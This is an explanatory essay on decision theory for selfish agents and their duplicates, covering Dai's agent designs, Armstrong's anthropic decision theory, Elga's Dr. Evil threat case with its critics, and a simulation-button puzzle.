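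The argument for generosity also depends on the choice being given to a copy at random. Suppose Omega copies an agent that wants paperclips and alters one copy so that it wants paperweights. Omega then lets a randomly chosen copy make either 1,000 of the objects it wants or 1,000,000 of the objects the other copy wants. If both copies are generous and would make what the other wants, each can expect 500,000 of the objects it wants, compared with 500 if neither is generous. Now suppose Omega always gives the choice to the copy that wants paperweights. The original agent would still like that copy to make paperclips, but the copy no longer gains anything by being generous, so it is hard to see why it should agree.

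### Dai's three designs for a selfish agent

Dai asks how someone would build a selfish agent, and finds three possibilities in existing theory.

An agent could care only about its own perceptions. Dai gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its observations and tries to maximise the reward it receives.

An agent could instead have a fixed utility function over the state of the whole world, as UDT agents do. If that function included a detailed description of the agent from the start, the agent would want good things to happen to whoever fits the description.

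Alternatively, an agent's concern could narrow as it learns. It would begin by caring about everyone, and after each observation it would stop caring about anyone who had not made the same observation. Two copies in identical rooms would care about each other until they read different notes.

According to Dai, only the agent with the fixed description is reflectively consistent, meaning that it would not choose to replace its own way of deciding. The other two refuse to pay the Counterfactual Mugger, although before the toss they would have wanted to commit to paying. One comment explains the refusal with a simplified AIXI that considers only two equally likely environments, one for each side of the coin. When it learns that it has lost the toss, it assigns probability 1 to the losing environment, where paying is a pure loss. The agent with narrowing concern refuses because it no longer cares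 about a counterpart that saw the coin land the other way. Both agents also keep the unit in the transfer case.

Readers doubted that this argument applies to AIXI. AIXI considers only computable environments, and no computer program can fully implement AIXI, so none of those environments can contain an exact copy of it. If Omega copied AIXI to predict its choice, all of AIXI's models of the copy would be wrong. Dai's argument is easier to defend for simpler agents that care only about what they perceive.

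The consistent design, however, does not fit humans, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. Dai suggests that people may have one of the two inconsistent designs, or may have started with one and later changed themselves into agents with fixed values.

Researchers have also studied formally whether an agent's design survives the agent's own scrutiny. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when agents keep their properties over time. Earlier work on agents that must prove their actions meet some standard was hampered by Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. *Understanding Trust* instead considers agents that maximise expected utility, and sketches basic results for several versions of UDT.

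### Can an agent stay selfish and still be consistent?

One reader of Dai's post objected that an agent does not need a description of itself because it can simply point to itself. A file offset, a number giving a position in a computer's storage, works the same way. It leads to the right data as long as it stays on the same computer, even if someone moves that computer to another building, but it leads to something else on a computer with different files.

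Pointing may well explain how humans can be selfish, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between copies. If someone duplicates the whole computer, each machine's offset leads to that machine's own data. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares this to two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries.

An obvious repair, then, is to replace "I" with a fixed description of one individual before the copying. Suppose the description picks out whoever has the original body, and that a coin decides which copy chooses in the transfer case. If the original is the chooser, it keeps the unit. If the new copy is the chooser, it gives 2 units to the original, because its own pleasure counts for nothing in its values. The table compares this with two other ways the copies might value each other:

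| What each copy values | Original expects | New copy expects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only itself | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both copies equally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the original | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

This repair removes the disagreement, since both copies now want the same thing and always will, but it makes one copy entirely devoted to someone else. The repair suits an agent that already cares only about its original body. An egoist that thinks it could become either copy would rather have both copies count equally, which it values at 1, compared with 0.75 for the fixed description. A description based on code and memories would fit both copies when they first wake, so an agent that used one would value them equally and be selfish towards the rest of the world but not towards its copy.

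Dai considers freezing the agent's present values instead. An AI with narrowing concern would choose to do this, because a successor that always keeps its current values will serve them best. If it freezes its values before the copying, both copies will care about each other and the chooser will give, but if it waits until it learns that it is the chooser, it will keep the unit and remain permanently indifferent to the other copy.

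Dai observes that a person could come to see the change in their values as a mistake and prefer to rewind to the values they had before it. A chooser that rewound to just before the copying would give up its unit. But it is hard to say why it should stop there, because earlier observations narrowed its concern in the same way. Dai points out that someone who rewinds to before their first observation is no longer selfish at all.

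People could also keep their inconsistent way of deciding, perhaps because they value deciding in a way that isn't too alien to them. Dai does not choose between these options and concludes that selfishness may raise as many hard philosophical problems as altruism.

The copies could sometimes avoid the problem by bargaining. If the recipient could promise to hand back 1.5 of its 2 units, a selfish chooser would give. But the recipient would also be selfish, so it would break the promise unless something enforced it.

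### How selfish copies bet

Armstrong argues that selfishness is harder to define than altruism, and shows that two reasonable definitions lead to different choices. The setting is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers called "halfers" think she should give heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes, and "thirders" think she should give it 1/3. In a version with copies, a machine creates one person after heads, and two people in identical rooms after tails.

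Armstrong sets the dispute about probability aside and asks what Beauty should do. The answers rest on three principles:

- Agents can commit their future copies to a decision, as long as the copies remember the commitment and have the same preferences.
- How a problem came about makes no difference if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same.
- If two situations allow the same combinations of decisions by the copies, and each combination gives every agent the same utility in both, the agents should decide in the same way in both.

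The last of these is the principle of linked decisions. It considers the copies' choices together, so the calculation leaves out outcomes in which one copy accepts an offer and the other rejects it. Armstrong needs it for selfish copies because their preferences differ, which means the principle about commitment does not cover them. A causal decision theorist could object that linking the decisions already assumes something like EDT. Armstrong replies that all agents, including causal ones, would want others to follow the principle, especially their own future copies. That is a good reason to build the principle into one's copies, but a selfish copy that doubts it could still ask why it should follow the principle now.

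Suppose each person who wakes can buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Call the two people who might exist Beauty and Snow White. Beauty exists alone with probability 1/4, Snow White exists alone with probability 1/4, and both exist with probability 1/2. If everyone who wakes buys the coupon, Beauty values the results as follows:

| Beauty's values | Heads, only Beauty exists | Heads, only Snow White exists | Tails, both exist | Highest price |
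|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic, adds up everyone's gains | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | 2/3 |
| "Psychologically" selfish | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| "Physically" selfish | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 2/3 |

A psychologically selfish agent cares about whoever carries on its mind. If only one person exists, it values that person, because the two are mentally identical. A physically selfish agent cares only about its own body and is indifferent to a world in which it doesn't exist. (The value it puts on not existing makes no difference to this bet, but would matter if its choice decided who exists.)

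At a price of 60p, the altruist expects to lose 60p after heads and gain a total of 80p after tails, so she buys for an average gain of 10p. The psychologically selfish agent counts only one of the gains after tails. She is equally likely to lose 60p or gain 40p, an average loss of 10p, so she declines. The physically selfish agent ignores half of the cases in which the coin lands heads, so she expects to gain 5p and buys.

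We therefore can't tell whether an agent is selfish from whether it buys at 60p. Two agents with quite different values buy at that price, and both the psychologically selfish agent and an altruist who cares about the average gain per copy would decline.

*Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* argues that selfish agents should pay up to 2/3. In its argument, a "submissive gnome" is already in each cell before the coin toss. A gnome is certain to see a human if the coin lands tails, but has only an even chance if it lands heads, because the one human could then be in either cell. So when a gnome sees a human, tails is twice as likely as heads. A gnome that takes on that human's selfish goals should pay up to 2/3 on the human's behalf.

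This is a good argument for physical selfishness, but it doesn't rule out the psychological kind. The gnome serves a particular human and has no stake in a cell that stays empty. A psychologically selfish agent would object that it does have a stake in an identical person in the other cell, if that person is the only one who exists. The everyday meaning of selfishness doesn't decide between the two definitions, because they agree in ordinary life, where each person has a single future.

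Suppose an agent mixes the definitions by averaging over everyone it might be, but ignoring worlds in which it knows it does not exist. Before it learns whether it is Beauty or Snow White, it will pay up to 50p for the coupon. If it learns that it is Beauty, it drops the case in which only Snow White exists and will pay up to 67p, and the same happens if it learns that it is Snow White. So it turns down the coupon at 60p even though it knows it will want it at that price once it learns which one it is. Like Dai's egoist, it has reason to edit itself before it finds out.

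Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents that can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so. That seems right for most definitions that rely on the word "me", but not for a fixed description of one individual. Dai is more cautious about the wider approach of treating puzzles about self-location as differences in preference. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists among its open problems whether that approach is correct and, if it is, where the preferences would come from.

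### Linking the decisions of agents that are not identical

The three principles apply only to identical agents, but Armstrong's anthropic decision theory extends the results to agents that differ. In this theory, a "linking" is a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it.

In the twin dilemma, the belief "we will choose alike" is self-confirming. If both copies hold it, each expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so both cooperate. The belief "we will choose differently" proves false if both hold it, because each then expects 0 from cooperating and 5 from defecting, so both defect. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking (a belief about how agents' choices are related) with any other agent that would do the same, and then maximises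 expected utility given that linking.

The agents don't need to have identical tastes. Suppose two altruists can buy the Sleeping Beauty coupon, and each has an independent 50% chance of liking its colour enough to value it at 5p more. One who likes the colour would pay up to about 72p, and one who doesn't would pay up to about 67p. They can still safely believe they will choose alike at any price outside that range.

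Armstrong does not offer a complete theory for unequal roles. Agents in different positions may disagree about who should get most of the gains, and the theory needs an agreed way to divide them. In Dai's transfer case, the recipient makes no decision, so a selfish chooser cannot gain by linking its decision to the recipient's. Armstrong notes that a common ancestor of two agents would want both to accept every device that made them cooperate. Dai's egoist would want this too, but it has to install the device before it is copied.

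### When the other copy has already cooperated

An agent can cooperate with its copy because it cares about the copy, or because it expects the copy to choose as it does. Both motives lead to cooperation in the ordinary twin dilemma, but they lead to different choices if the agent learns that its copy has already cooperated and can't change its choice. With the same payoffs, the agent now gets 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting. A selfish agent that was relying on the correlation will defect, because it already knows what the copy did. An agent that cares equally about itself and its copy will still cooperate, because their combined payoff is 6 if it cooperates and 5 if it defects.

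The correlation between the agent's choice and its copy's depends on whether the agent knows what the copy chose, not on who chooses first. Learning the copy's choice gives the agent an input that its copy never had. If the copy had already pressed a button but the agent didn't know which one, the two would still be running the same code on the same inputs, and the correlation would be as strong as before.

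A third kind of agent complicates this picture. Suppose a coin decides which copy moves first, and the second copy always hears what the first one did. Before the copying, an agent that could become either copy would value three possible policies as follows:

- always cooperate: 3
- cooperate when moving first, but defect after hearing that the other cooperated: (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5
- always defect: 1

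A UDT agent that gives the two roles equal weight cooperates even after it learns its role. It behaves like an agent that cares equally about both copies, because the average payoff over the two roles is always half the total. Continued cooperation shows only that the agent is not judging the outcome by its own payoff from that point on. It might care about its copy, or it might be following the policy it would have chosen before it knew its role.

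In the symmetric dilemma, an agent editing itself before it is copied only needs to make its copies expect each other to choose alike. That doesn't help in the transfer case or when the other copy has already moved. In those cases, the agent has to change what its copies value or commit them to a policy.

### Does a copy owe anything to its earlier self?

Suppose the egoist makes no edit, and the chooser keeps its unit of pleasure. Some philosophers see nothing irrational in that. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni doubts that rationality requires people to do what they earlier wanted themselves to do. He draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, according to which "you" at different times are not a single decision-maker. If that is true of one person on Monday and Tuesday, it must also be true of an agent and a copy that wakes up in a different room.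 The original's wishes are then just someone else's wishes to the copy. Schwarz similarly argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that possibilities an agent can no longer choose are irrelevant to what it should do now.

Defenders of consistency often reply that outsiders can exploit agents whose preferences change predictably. In the transfer case, a broker could offer the original egoist a device that forces the chooser to give, for 0.4 units. The egoist accepts because it expects to gain 0.5 units from the device. After the copying, the broker offers to remove the device for 0.9 units, and the chooser accepts because removal gains it 1 unit. The chooser keeps its unit, as it would have without the broker, but the broker has collected 1.3 units.

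The example shows that the disagreement costs money, but it does not prove that the chooser made a mistake or show which of the two should give way. If the original and the chooser really are separate decision-makers with opposed interests, the broker is like a lawyer who takes fees from both sides of a dispute, and each side paid for something it wanted at the time.

The original still has a reason to edit itself despite the objection, because that reason does not depend on any duty to be consistent. Before the copying, the egoist cares about the pleasure its copies will feel, and it can foresee that they will miss an opportunity if it keeps its current values. Editing those values raises its expected pleasure from 0.5 to 1, so the edit is rational by its standards at that moment alone. Only an agent with no concern for its future versions would have no motive to make the edit. Such an agent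 could stay selfish forever without contradiction, but it would also have no objection to walking off a cliff, because it would not care about the later version that hit the ground.

A chooser that never received the edit can accept that the original would have wanted it to give, and that it would have wanted the same thing itself an hour ago, but still find no reason to give among the things it values now. An advocate of UDT can say it should follow the policy it would have chosen before the copying. But a selfish chooser can reply that this policy served an agent that might have become either copy, whereas it already knows which copy it is.

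## Should an agent give in when its duplicates are threatened?

A selfish agent that knows which copy it is can ignore what happens to the others. One that doesn't know is easier to threaten, because it may be the copy that suffers.

The standard example comes from Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages, sends him a message saying that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading this message. If Dup goes through the motions of surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

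The Force cannot reach Dr. Evil, and he does not care about duplicates. Before the message came, he could have dismissed any duplicate as a deluded prisoner. Elga thinks this reasoning fails once Dr. Evil has read the message, because he then knows that two people are in his state and that one of them is in the Force's laboratory. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should consider himself equally likely to be Dup or Dr. Evil, and that he should surrender.

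### The argument for equal credence

One objection is that Dr. Evil remembers growing up as Dr. Evil and should trust his memories. Elga answers with the case of O'Leary, who knows that he will wake at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier waking, but he can't conclude that it is 1:00, because he would remember none at 2:00 either. Similarly, Dr. Evil can't use his memories to work out whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup, because Dup has the same memories.

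This shows only that Dr. Evil should be unsure. To argue for a credence (degree of belief) of one half, Elga defends a principle called Indifference, which concerns "centred worlds". A centred world is a complete way the world might be, plus a particular person and time within it. Under Indifference, two centred worlds deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centres cannot tell their situations apart. Elga limits the principle to a single possible world because he thinks it would be absurd to give equal credence to the ordinary world and to a different world in which one is a brain in a vat.

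The argument for Indifference starts with a man called Al. While he sleeps, researchers duplicate him, and the next morning both men wake in indistinguishable states. Al knew the plan in advance. Elga adds a coin with a 10% chance of heads, which the researchers toss but which makes no difference to the duplication. Al then has four possibilities to consider when he wakes, and Elga makes three claims about them:

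1. Al's credence in heads should be 10%, because that was the coin's chance and he has learned nothing new about it.
2. If he learned that he was Al, his credence in heads should stay at 10%, because the researchers duplicate him either way.
3. If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads should still be 10%.

By claims 2 and 3, "heads and Al" is one ninth as likely as "tails and Al" and one ninth as likely as "tails and duplicate". The two tails cases are therefore equally likely, at 45% each. That makes the probability of "heads and Al" 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate". Al's credence that he is Al is 45% plus 5%, or one half.

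Elga defends the controversial claim 3 with another version of the story. If the coin lands heads, the researchers let Al wake and put the duplicate into a coma. If it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes then knows exactly what claim 3 describes. Elga argues that he has learned nothing about the coin, since someone was going to wake in this state however it landed. If Al could trust his memories, he would conclude with relief that the coin had landed heads. But the duplicate would conclude the same after tails, so Al could foresee that whoever woke would be confident of heads, which had only a 10% chance.

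Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, reply that this argument is circular. Let a be Al's credence that he is Al when both men wake. By Bayes' theorem, his credence in heads in the coma case should be 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)). If a is 0.5, this is 10%, as Elga claims. If a is 0.9, it is 50%. Claim 3 is therefore true only if Al already thinks he is equally likely to be either man. Elga told them by email that one can accept claim 3 as an undefended premise if it is plausible on its own. They agree that this removes the circularity, but they don't find the claim plausible. They object to the proof but not to the advice, because they still consider equal credence reasonable when nothing favours either possibility.

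### Does ignorance justify a probability of one half?

In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson also objects to the advice. Weatherson distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, and has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. The price of copper in twenty years, an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes, is a case of uncertainty, because nobody has comparable grounds for a precise probability about it. Weatherson thinks that an agent who doesn't know which duplicate it is also faces uncertainty.

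On this view, a range of probabilities represents Dr. Evil's state of mind better than a single number does. To treat the two possibilities alike, he only has to give both the same range, which could be 40% to 60%, 20% to 80%, or even 0% to 100%.

To show what is wrong with claim 3, Weatherson describes a gambler, Mack, who rolls a die to choose which of six horses to back. Jane knows his method but knows nothing about the horses. She thinks the probability that the die landed on 2 is 1/6, until she hears Mack celebrating a win. She now knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won, and she has no idea how probable it was that horse 2 would win. In the coma case, Al's credence in heads likewise becomes as vague as his credence that he is Al. Weatherson accepts that Al has no reason to raise or lower his credence in heads, but denies that this is a reason to keep it at 10%.

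The best reply is in Builes's *Center Indifference and Skepticism*. Nothing about two indistinguishable rooms favours a range of, say, 31.7% to 75.3% over any other. The least arbitrary range is 0% to 100%, but on the usual interpretation of such ranges, someone with that range would not be more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that they were in a particular room. Weatherson could answer that a vague state of mind has no exact limits and that the endpoints are only a way of modelling it. Still, the reply shows that giving up one half does not eliminate arbitrary numbers.

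Builes has another argument against favouring one position over the other. If Dr. Evil thinks he is probably the safe one, Dup thinks the same about himself. They then disagree about who will probably be tortured, even though they have the same evidence. Weatherson's ranges avoid this disagreement because they treat the two positions alike.

Weatherson also shows that Indifference has odd results when there are infinitely many duplicates. Each duplicate must assign zero credence to being any particular one, while being certain of being one of them. Builes is willing to accept this, but adds that one can restrict the principle to finite cases, such as Dr. Evil's.

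A newer proposal uses precise but unequal probabilities. Some cosmological theories predict huge numbers of "Boltzmann brains", which form by chance, have random experiences and vanish. If most beings with a scientist's evidence are such brains, a scientist who assigns equal credence to being each of them must doubt either the theory or their own senses. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines a bias against being someone who is massively deceived. With a discount factor of 0.1, a deceived person gets a tenth of the probability of an undeceived one. If Dup counts as deceived, Dr. Evil's credence that he is Dup falls to 1/11, or about 9%.

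The bias causes problems. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether the only person alive on Tuesday is deceived (heads) or not (tails). In one version of the theory, someone who knows that it is Monday should be 20/31, or about 65%, confident of heads, although nobody has tossed the coin yet. Another version avoids this by assigning some probability to never having existed. It is also unclear whether Dup is deceived in the relevant sense. Dogramaci and colleagues give the example of someone who knowingly turns on a red light, which makes a white wall look red. That person is not misled, and neither is a duplicate who has read an honest message and knows that he may be in a laboratory.

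### Do these credences do any work?

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that rationality doesn't favor any consistent assignment of such credences over another. Someone who wakes without a clock is unsure of the time, but a biological process determined when they woke, and facts about that process make some guesses better than others. Adlam holds that no process put a particular person into Dr. Evil's body or Dup's. Both people exist, and there is no further physical fact for a guess to get right. Adlam rejects Elga's use of the coma case for a similar reason. The coin's 10% chance is a good guide in that case because only one man wakes and the coin determines which, but it can't distinguish the two men when both wake.

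In Adlam's main example, someone goes to sleep, and experimenters make five copies of the person and destroy the original body. They assign the copies the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random, keep them in comas for a year, and feed each in proportion to its number. When the copies wake, each must bet on its number before it can notice its own weight. The copies are in identical mental states, so they all make the same bet.

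If they want the largest total winnings, they should bet on 1, because two of them will win. They will then behave as if each thought it equally likely to be any of the five. But if they care more about heavier copies, and the copy numbered 10 will be more than twice as heavy as each copy numbered 1, they should all bet on 10, as if they thought they were more likely to be the heavy one. Even if they know everything about the experiment, they may have no evidence that favours one bet. Adlam concludes that the credences only reflect how much the copies care about one another. In an ordinary bet, by contrast, someone who has decided to maximise their winnings still has to find out how the coin or die behaves.

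In a shorter piece, *Questioning Self-Location*, Adlam imagines that one duplicate will die soon after the experiment. The others might reasonably ignore its winnings, since it won't live to enjoy them. By the same reasoning, a Dr. Evil who cares only about the man on the moon can act as if he were certain he is that man.

This is persuasive about bets but less so about torture. Someone frightened by the message wants to know whether he will be in pain, and if he is Dup, deciding not to care about Dup will not make it hurt less. Adlam could answer that the fear is a form of concern for both men. On either view, the decision whether to surrender can be calculated in the same way, using a number for how much Dup's fate counts, whether that number measures belief or concern. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory also works without a probability of being a particular copy.

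### When should a selfish agent surrender?

Suppose Dr. Evil would lose 60 units of utility by giving up the battlestation, and Dup would lose 100 by being tortured. Dup has no real battlestation, so he would lose nothing by surrendering.

| | The agent is Dr. Evil | The agent is Dup |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender | −60 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0 | −100 |

If p is the agent's credence that he is Dup, surrendering is worth −60(1 − p) and refusing is worth −100p. Surrender is better when p is above 60/160, or 37.5%. In general, if losing the battlestation is worth −s and torture is worth −t, the threshold is s/(s + t). If the agent thinks he is equally likely to be Dup or the original, surrendering is worth −30 and refusing −50. At that credence, Elga's advice to surrender holds whenever torture is worse than losing the battlestation.

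| View | Weight on being Dup | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Equal credence | 50% | Surrenders |
| Narrow range | 40% to 60% | Surrenders, since the whole range is above 37.5% |
| Wide range | 20% to 80% | Depends on how he decides when the range straddles the threshold |
| Bias with a discount factor of 0.1 | 9% | Refuses |
| Concern only for the man on the moon | 0% | Refuses |

The dispute matters less as the threat gets worse. If torture has a disutility of 10,000, the threshold drops to about 0.6%, and even the agent with a 9% credence surrenders. Only an agent that gives Dup almost no weight still refuses. An agent whose range of credences extends down to zero still gets no clear answer.

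Elga finds it uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth should depend on a "brain race" between Dr. Evil and the Force. Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each in the same mental state as he is and each to be tortured if it ever surrendered. When he read the Force's message, he would think he was probably one of those brains and would refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of duplicates of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. With the losses above and equal credence, Dr. Evil surrenders only if the Force's duplicates outnumber his.

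### If the duplicate exists whatever the agent would do

In Elga's story, the Force has already made Dup, and nothing about Dr. Evil's character affected whether it did. Suppose a selfish CDT agent has equal credence in being Dr. Evil and being Dup. With the payoffs above, he surrenders because his expected payoff is −30 if he does and −50 if he doesn't. A selfish EDT agent with the same credences also surrenders. His choice is evidence about what the other man will do, but the other man's choice doesn't affect his payoff. Nor is his choice evidence about which man he is, since both will act alike.

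A UDT agent picks a policy for anyone who reads the message. If it counts both men equally, it surrenders, because surrender leads to a total loss of 60 and refusal to a total loss of 100. If its values contain a fixed description of the man on the moon, it refuses, because that man loses nothing when it refuses.

The selfish CDT agent's preferences change when he reads the message. Beforehand he is sure he is Dr. Evil, so if he expects to remain the man on the moon, he would lock his controls to make surrender impossible. Afterwards he would give up as much as 20 to have them unlocked. Dai's egoist also had a reason to bind itself before copying, but it wanted to make its copies more generous, whereas Dr. Evil wants to make his copies indifferent to torture.

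CDT and EDT can recommend different choices if both men also care about the plan itself. Suppose each man loses 60 if the real Dr. Evil surrenders. An EDT agent reasons that if he surrenders, so does the other man, so the plan fails and he loses 60. If he refuses, the plan goes ahead and he has a 50% chance of being tortured, an expected loss of 50, so he refuses. A CDT agent holds the other man's choice fixed. Surrendering then has a 50% chance of ruining the plan, an expected loss of 30, and a 50% chance of sparing him torture, an expected gain of 50. He therefore surrenders, as does his duplicate, and each loses 60. A UDT agent who weights the two men equally refuses, like the EDT agent, because the men lose less on average under a policy of refusing.

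### If the threatener duplicates only agents it expects to yield

Suppose that making a duplicate is expensive, so the Force first predicts whether Dr. Evil would surrender on reading the message. It makes Dup and sends the message only if it expects him to surrender. Otherwise it does nothing. The Force's predictions are right 95% of the time, and each man again cares only about his own fate.

| Policy | Chance that the Force makes a duplicate | Expected cost to Dr. Evil | Expected cost to Dup | Total |
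|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender | 95% | 57 | 0 | 57 |
| Refuse | 5% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

These figures treat a duplicate that the Force never makes as neither a gain nor a loss, an assumption that is more questionable when an agent's own choice creates the copies. A UDT agent that counts both men equally surrendered when the duplicate existed regardless, but it now refuses as long as the Force's error rate is below 37.5%. If the Force predicts perfectly, refusing carries no penalty, because the Force never threatens anyone who would refuse.

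CDT and EDT agents still surrender. By the time either agent reads the message, he knows that the Force has made a duplicate. The CDT agent cannot undo this. For the EDT agent, refusing would be evidence that the Force had misjudged him, but not evidence that Dup did not exist. Both compare −30 with −50, as before. The Force can predict this, so it threatens them 95% of the time. Either agent would want to become someone who refuses, if he could do so before the Force made its prediction.

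| | Duplicate exists regardless | Duplicate made only if the Force expects surrender |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, selfish | Surrenders | Surrenders |
| EDT, selfish | Surrenders | Surrenders |
| UDT, counts both men equally | Surrenders | Refuses |
| UDT, counts only the man on the moon | Refuses | Refuses |

The difficult case for UDT is the one refuser in twenty whom the Force misjudges. He reads the message, knows that the duplicate is real, and has an even chance of being that duplicate. Schwarz would presumably tell him to surrender, since he can no longer choose not to be threatened. A defender of UDT can reply that a policy of refusing prevents threats only if it covers this case too, because the Force would predict that an agent who gives in to actual threats will surrender. Both points are correct. By refusing, he accepts a worse prospect by his current selfish standards, as part of a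 policy that has meant he faced fewer threats. Whether he should keep to that policy is the same question on which the selfish chooser and its earlier self disagreed.

The case for refusing also depends on who is making threats. Suppose some threateners are indiscriminate and duplicate everyone, while the rest select their victims as the Force does, and the agent cannot tell them apart. With the same losses and accuracy, refusing has the lower expected loss only if fewer than about 57% of threateners are indiscriminate. If the agent can tell them apart, a UDT agent that counts both men equally will surrender to the indiscriminate ones and refuse the others. This gives selective threateners a reason to become indiscriminate. An agent that refused everyone would remove that incentive, but one of its duplicates would lose 100 each time a threatener went ahead anyway.

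## What if the choice itself decides how many copies exist?

Dr. Evil could affect whether the Philosophy Defense Force duplicated him only through its predictions about him. In other puzzles, an agent creates copies by making a particular choice and may not know whether it is the creator or one of the copies.

The simplest example is in *Simulation argument meets decision theory* (2014), by a forum user called pallas. A woman sits at a computer with two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If she presses "sim", the computer simulates 1,000 exact copies of her, and each copy faces what looks like the same choice. The copies' buttons don't create anyone. Everyone knows the set-up, nobody knows whether she is the original, and each cares only about her own payoff:

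| | Presses "sim" | Presses "not sim" |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 1 | 0.9 |
| A copy | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A woman who presses "sim" gets 0.1 more than if she presses "not sim", whether she is the original or a copy. But everyone chooses alike, so if she presses "sim", she should conclude that 1,001 people are in her situation and 1,000 of them are copies. If she follows Elga's principle and considers herself equally likely to be any of them, her expected payoff is (1 + 1,000 × 0.2)/1,001 = 201/1,001, or about 0.2. If she presses "not sim", there are no copies, so she is the original and gets 0.9 for certain.

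One reader worried that this reasoning is circular, because the best button depends on the agent's chance of being a copy, which depends on the button she presses. Another replied that she can work out her chance of being a copy under each option, then compare the results. An EDT agent does this and presses "not sim". A CDT agent uses the same probability p of being a copy for both options. It values "sim" at 1 − 0.8p and "not sim" at 0.9 − 0.8p, so it presses "sim" whatever p is.

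A UDT agent's choice depends on whose payoffs it counts:

| Whose payoffs the agent counts | "Sim" | "Not sim" | Button it presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original's | 1 | 0.9 | "Sim" |
| The total for everyone who exists | 201 | 0.9 | "Sim" |
| The average for everyone who exists | 0.2 | 0.9 | "Not sim" |

In earlier cases it made no difference whether an agent added up its copies' payoffs or averaged them, because the number of copies was fixed. Here the two methods lead to opposite choices. Adding up payoffs counts a copy that never exists as zero, so if life as a simulation were unpleasant enough to outweigh the 0.2, the total would favour "not sim" as well.

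### Is "sim" simply the better button?

Several readers thought the puzzle was trivial, since "sim" is better for the original and for a copy. This is a dominance argument, and such arguments can fail. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Schwarz's course text, discusses a student deciding whether to study, who might reason that she will either pass or fail, and that in either case she would rather not have studied. This is a mistake because studying makes her more likely to pass. The possibilities in a payoff table have to be independent of the acts. The chapter explains that CDT requires the act to have no causal influence on which possibility is actual, while EDT requires that the act is not evidence about it.

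The button case passes the first test, because pressing "sim" creates copies but doesn't turn the woman who presses it into one of them. It fails the second because pressing "sim" is strong evidence that she is a copy. The dominance argument therefore needs the causal standard. It also needs the assumption that she already is one particular person and cares only about what that person receives.

pallas thinks the case resembles Newcomb's problem, where dominance favours taking both boxes and the people who do so usually leave with much less. On this view, a woman's choice determines the probability of "which agent you have been all along", and she should take that into account even though she doesn't cause it.

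That conclusion follows for an EDT agent, but someone can take one box in Newcomb's problem and still press "sim". People who take one box usually leave richer than people who take both, whereas the original in the button case leaves with 1 if she presses "sim" and 0.9 if she refuses. Pressing lowers the average only because another 1,000 people exist and receive less than she does. An FDT agent can work out what would happen if its procedure output "sim", but it still has to know which of these people it is choosing for. One reader tried to extend timeless decision theory, FDT's forerunner, to the puzzle and stopped at the same question, "best outcome for whom?"

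### Better news or a better outcome?

Another reader argued that pressing "sim" makes nobody worse off and only worsens the original's evidence about who she is. The reader compared pressing it to erasing the strongest evidence of global warming from everyone's mind. People would then think a catastrophe less likely, although its actual likelihood would be the same. Similarly, an original who presses "sim" expects a lower payoff, although she will receive more.

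This is a version of an old complaint about EDT, which Gallow describes in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* (2020). Causal decision theorists accuse EDT agents of "managing the news", which means choosing an act because it would be good news, even if it makes things worse. Richard Jeffrey, who defended EDT, replied that there is no real difference between preferring something as an act and preferring it as news, because the agent makes the news.

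The comparison with global warming is inexact. Erasing the evidence of warming would leave everyone too optimistic, whereas nearly everyone who concludes from pressing "sim" that she is probably a copy really is one. Pressing "sim" also creates 1,000 people, so it changes more than beliefs.

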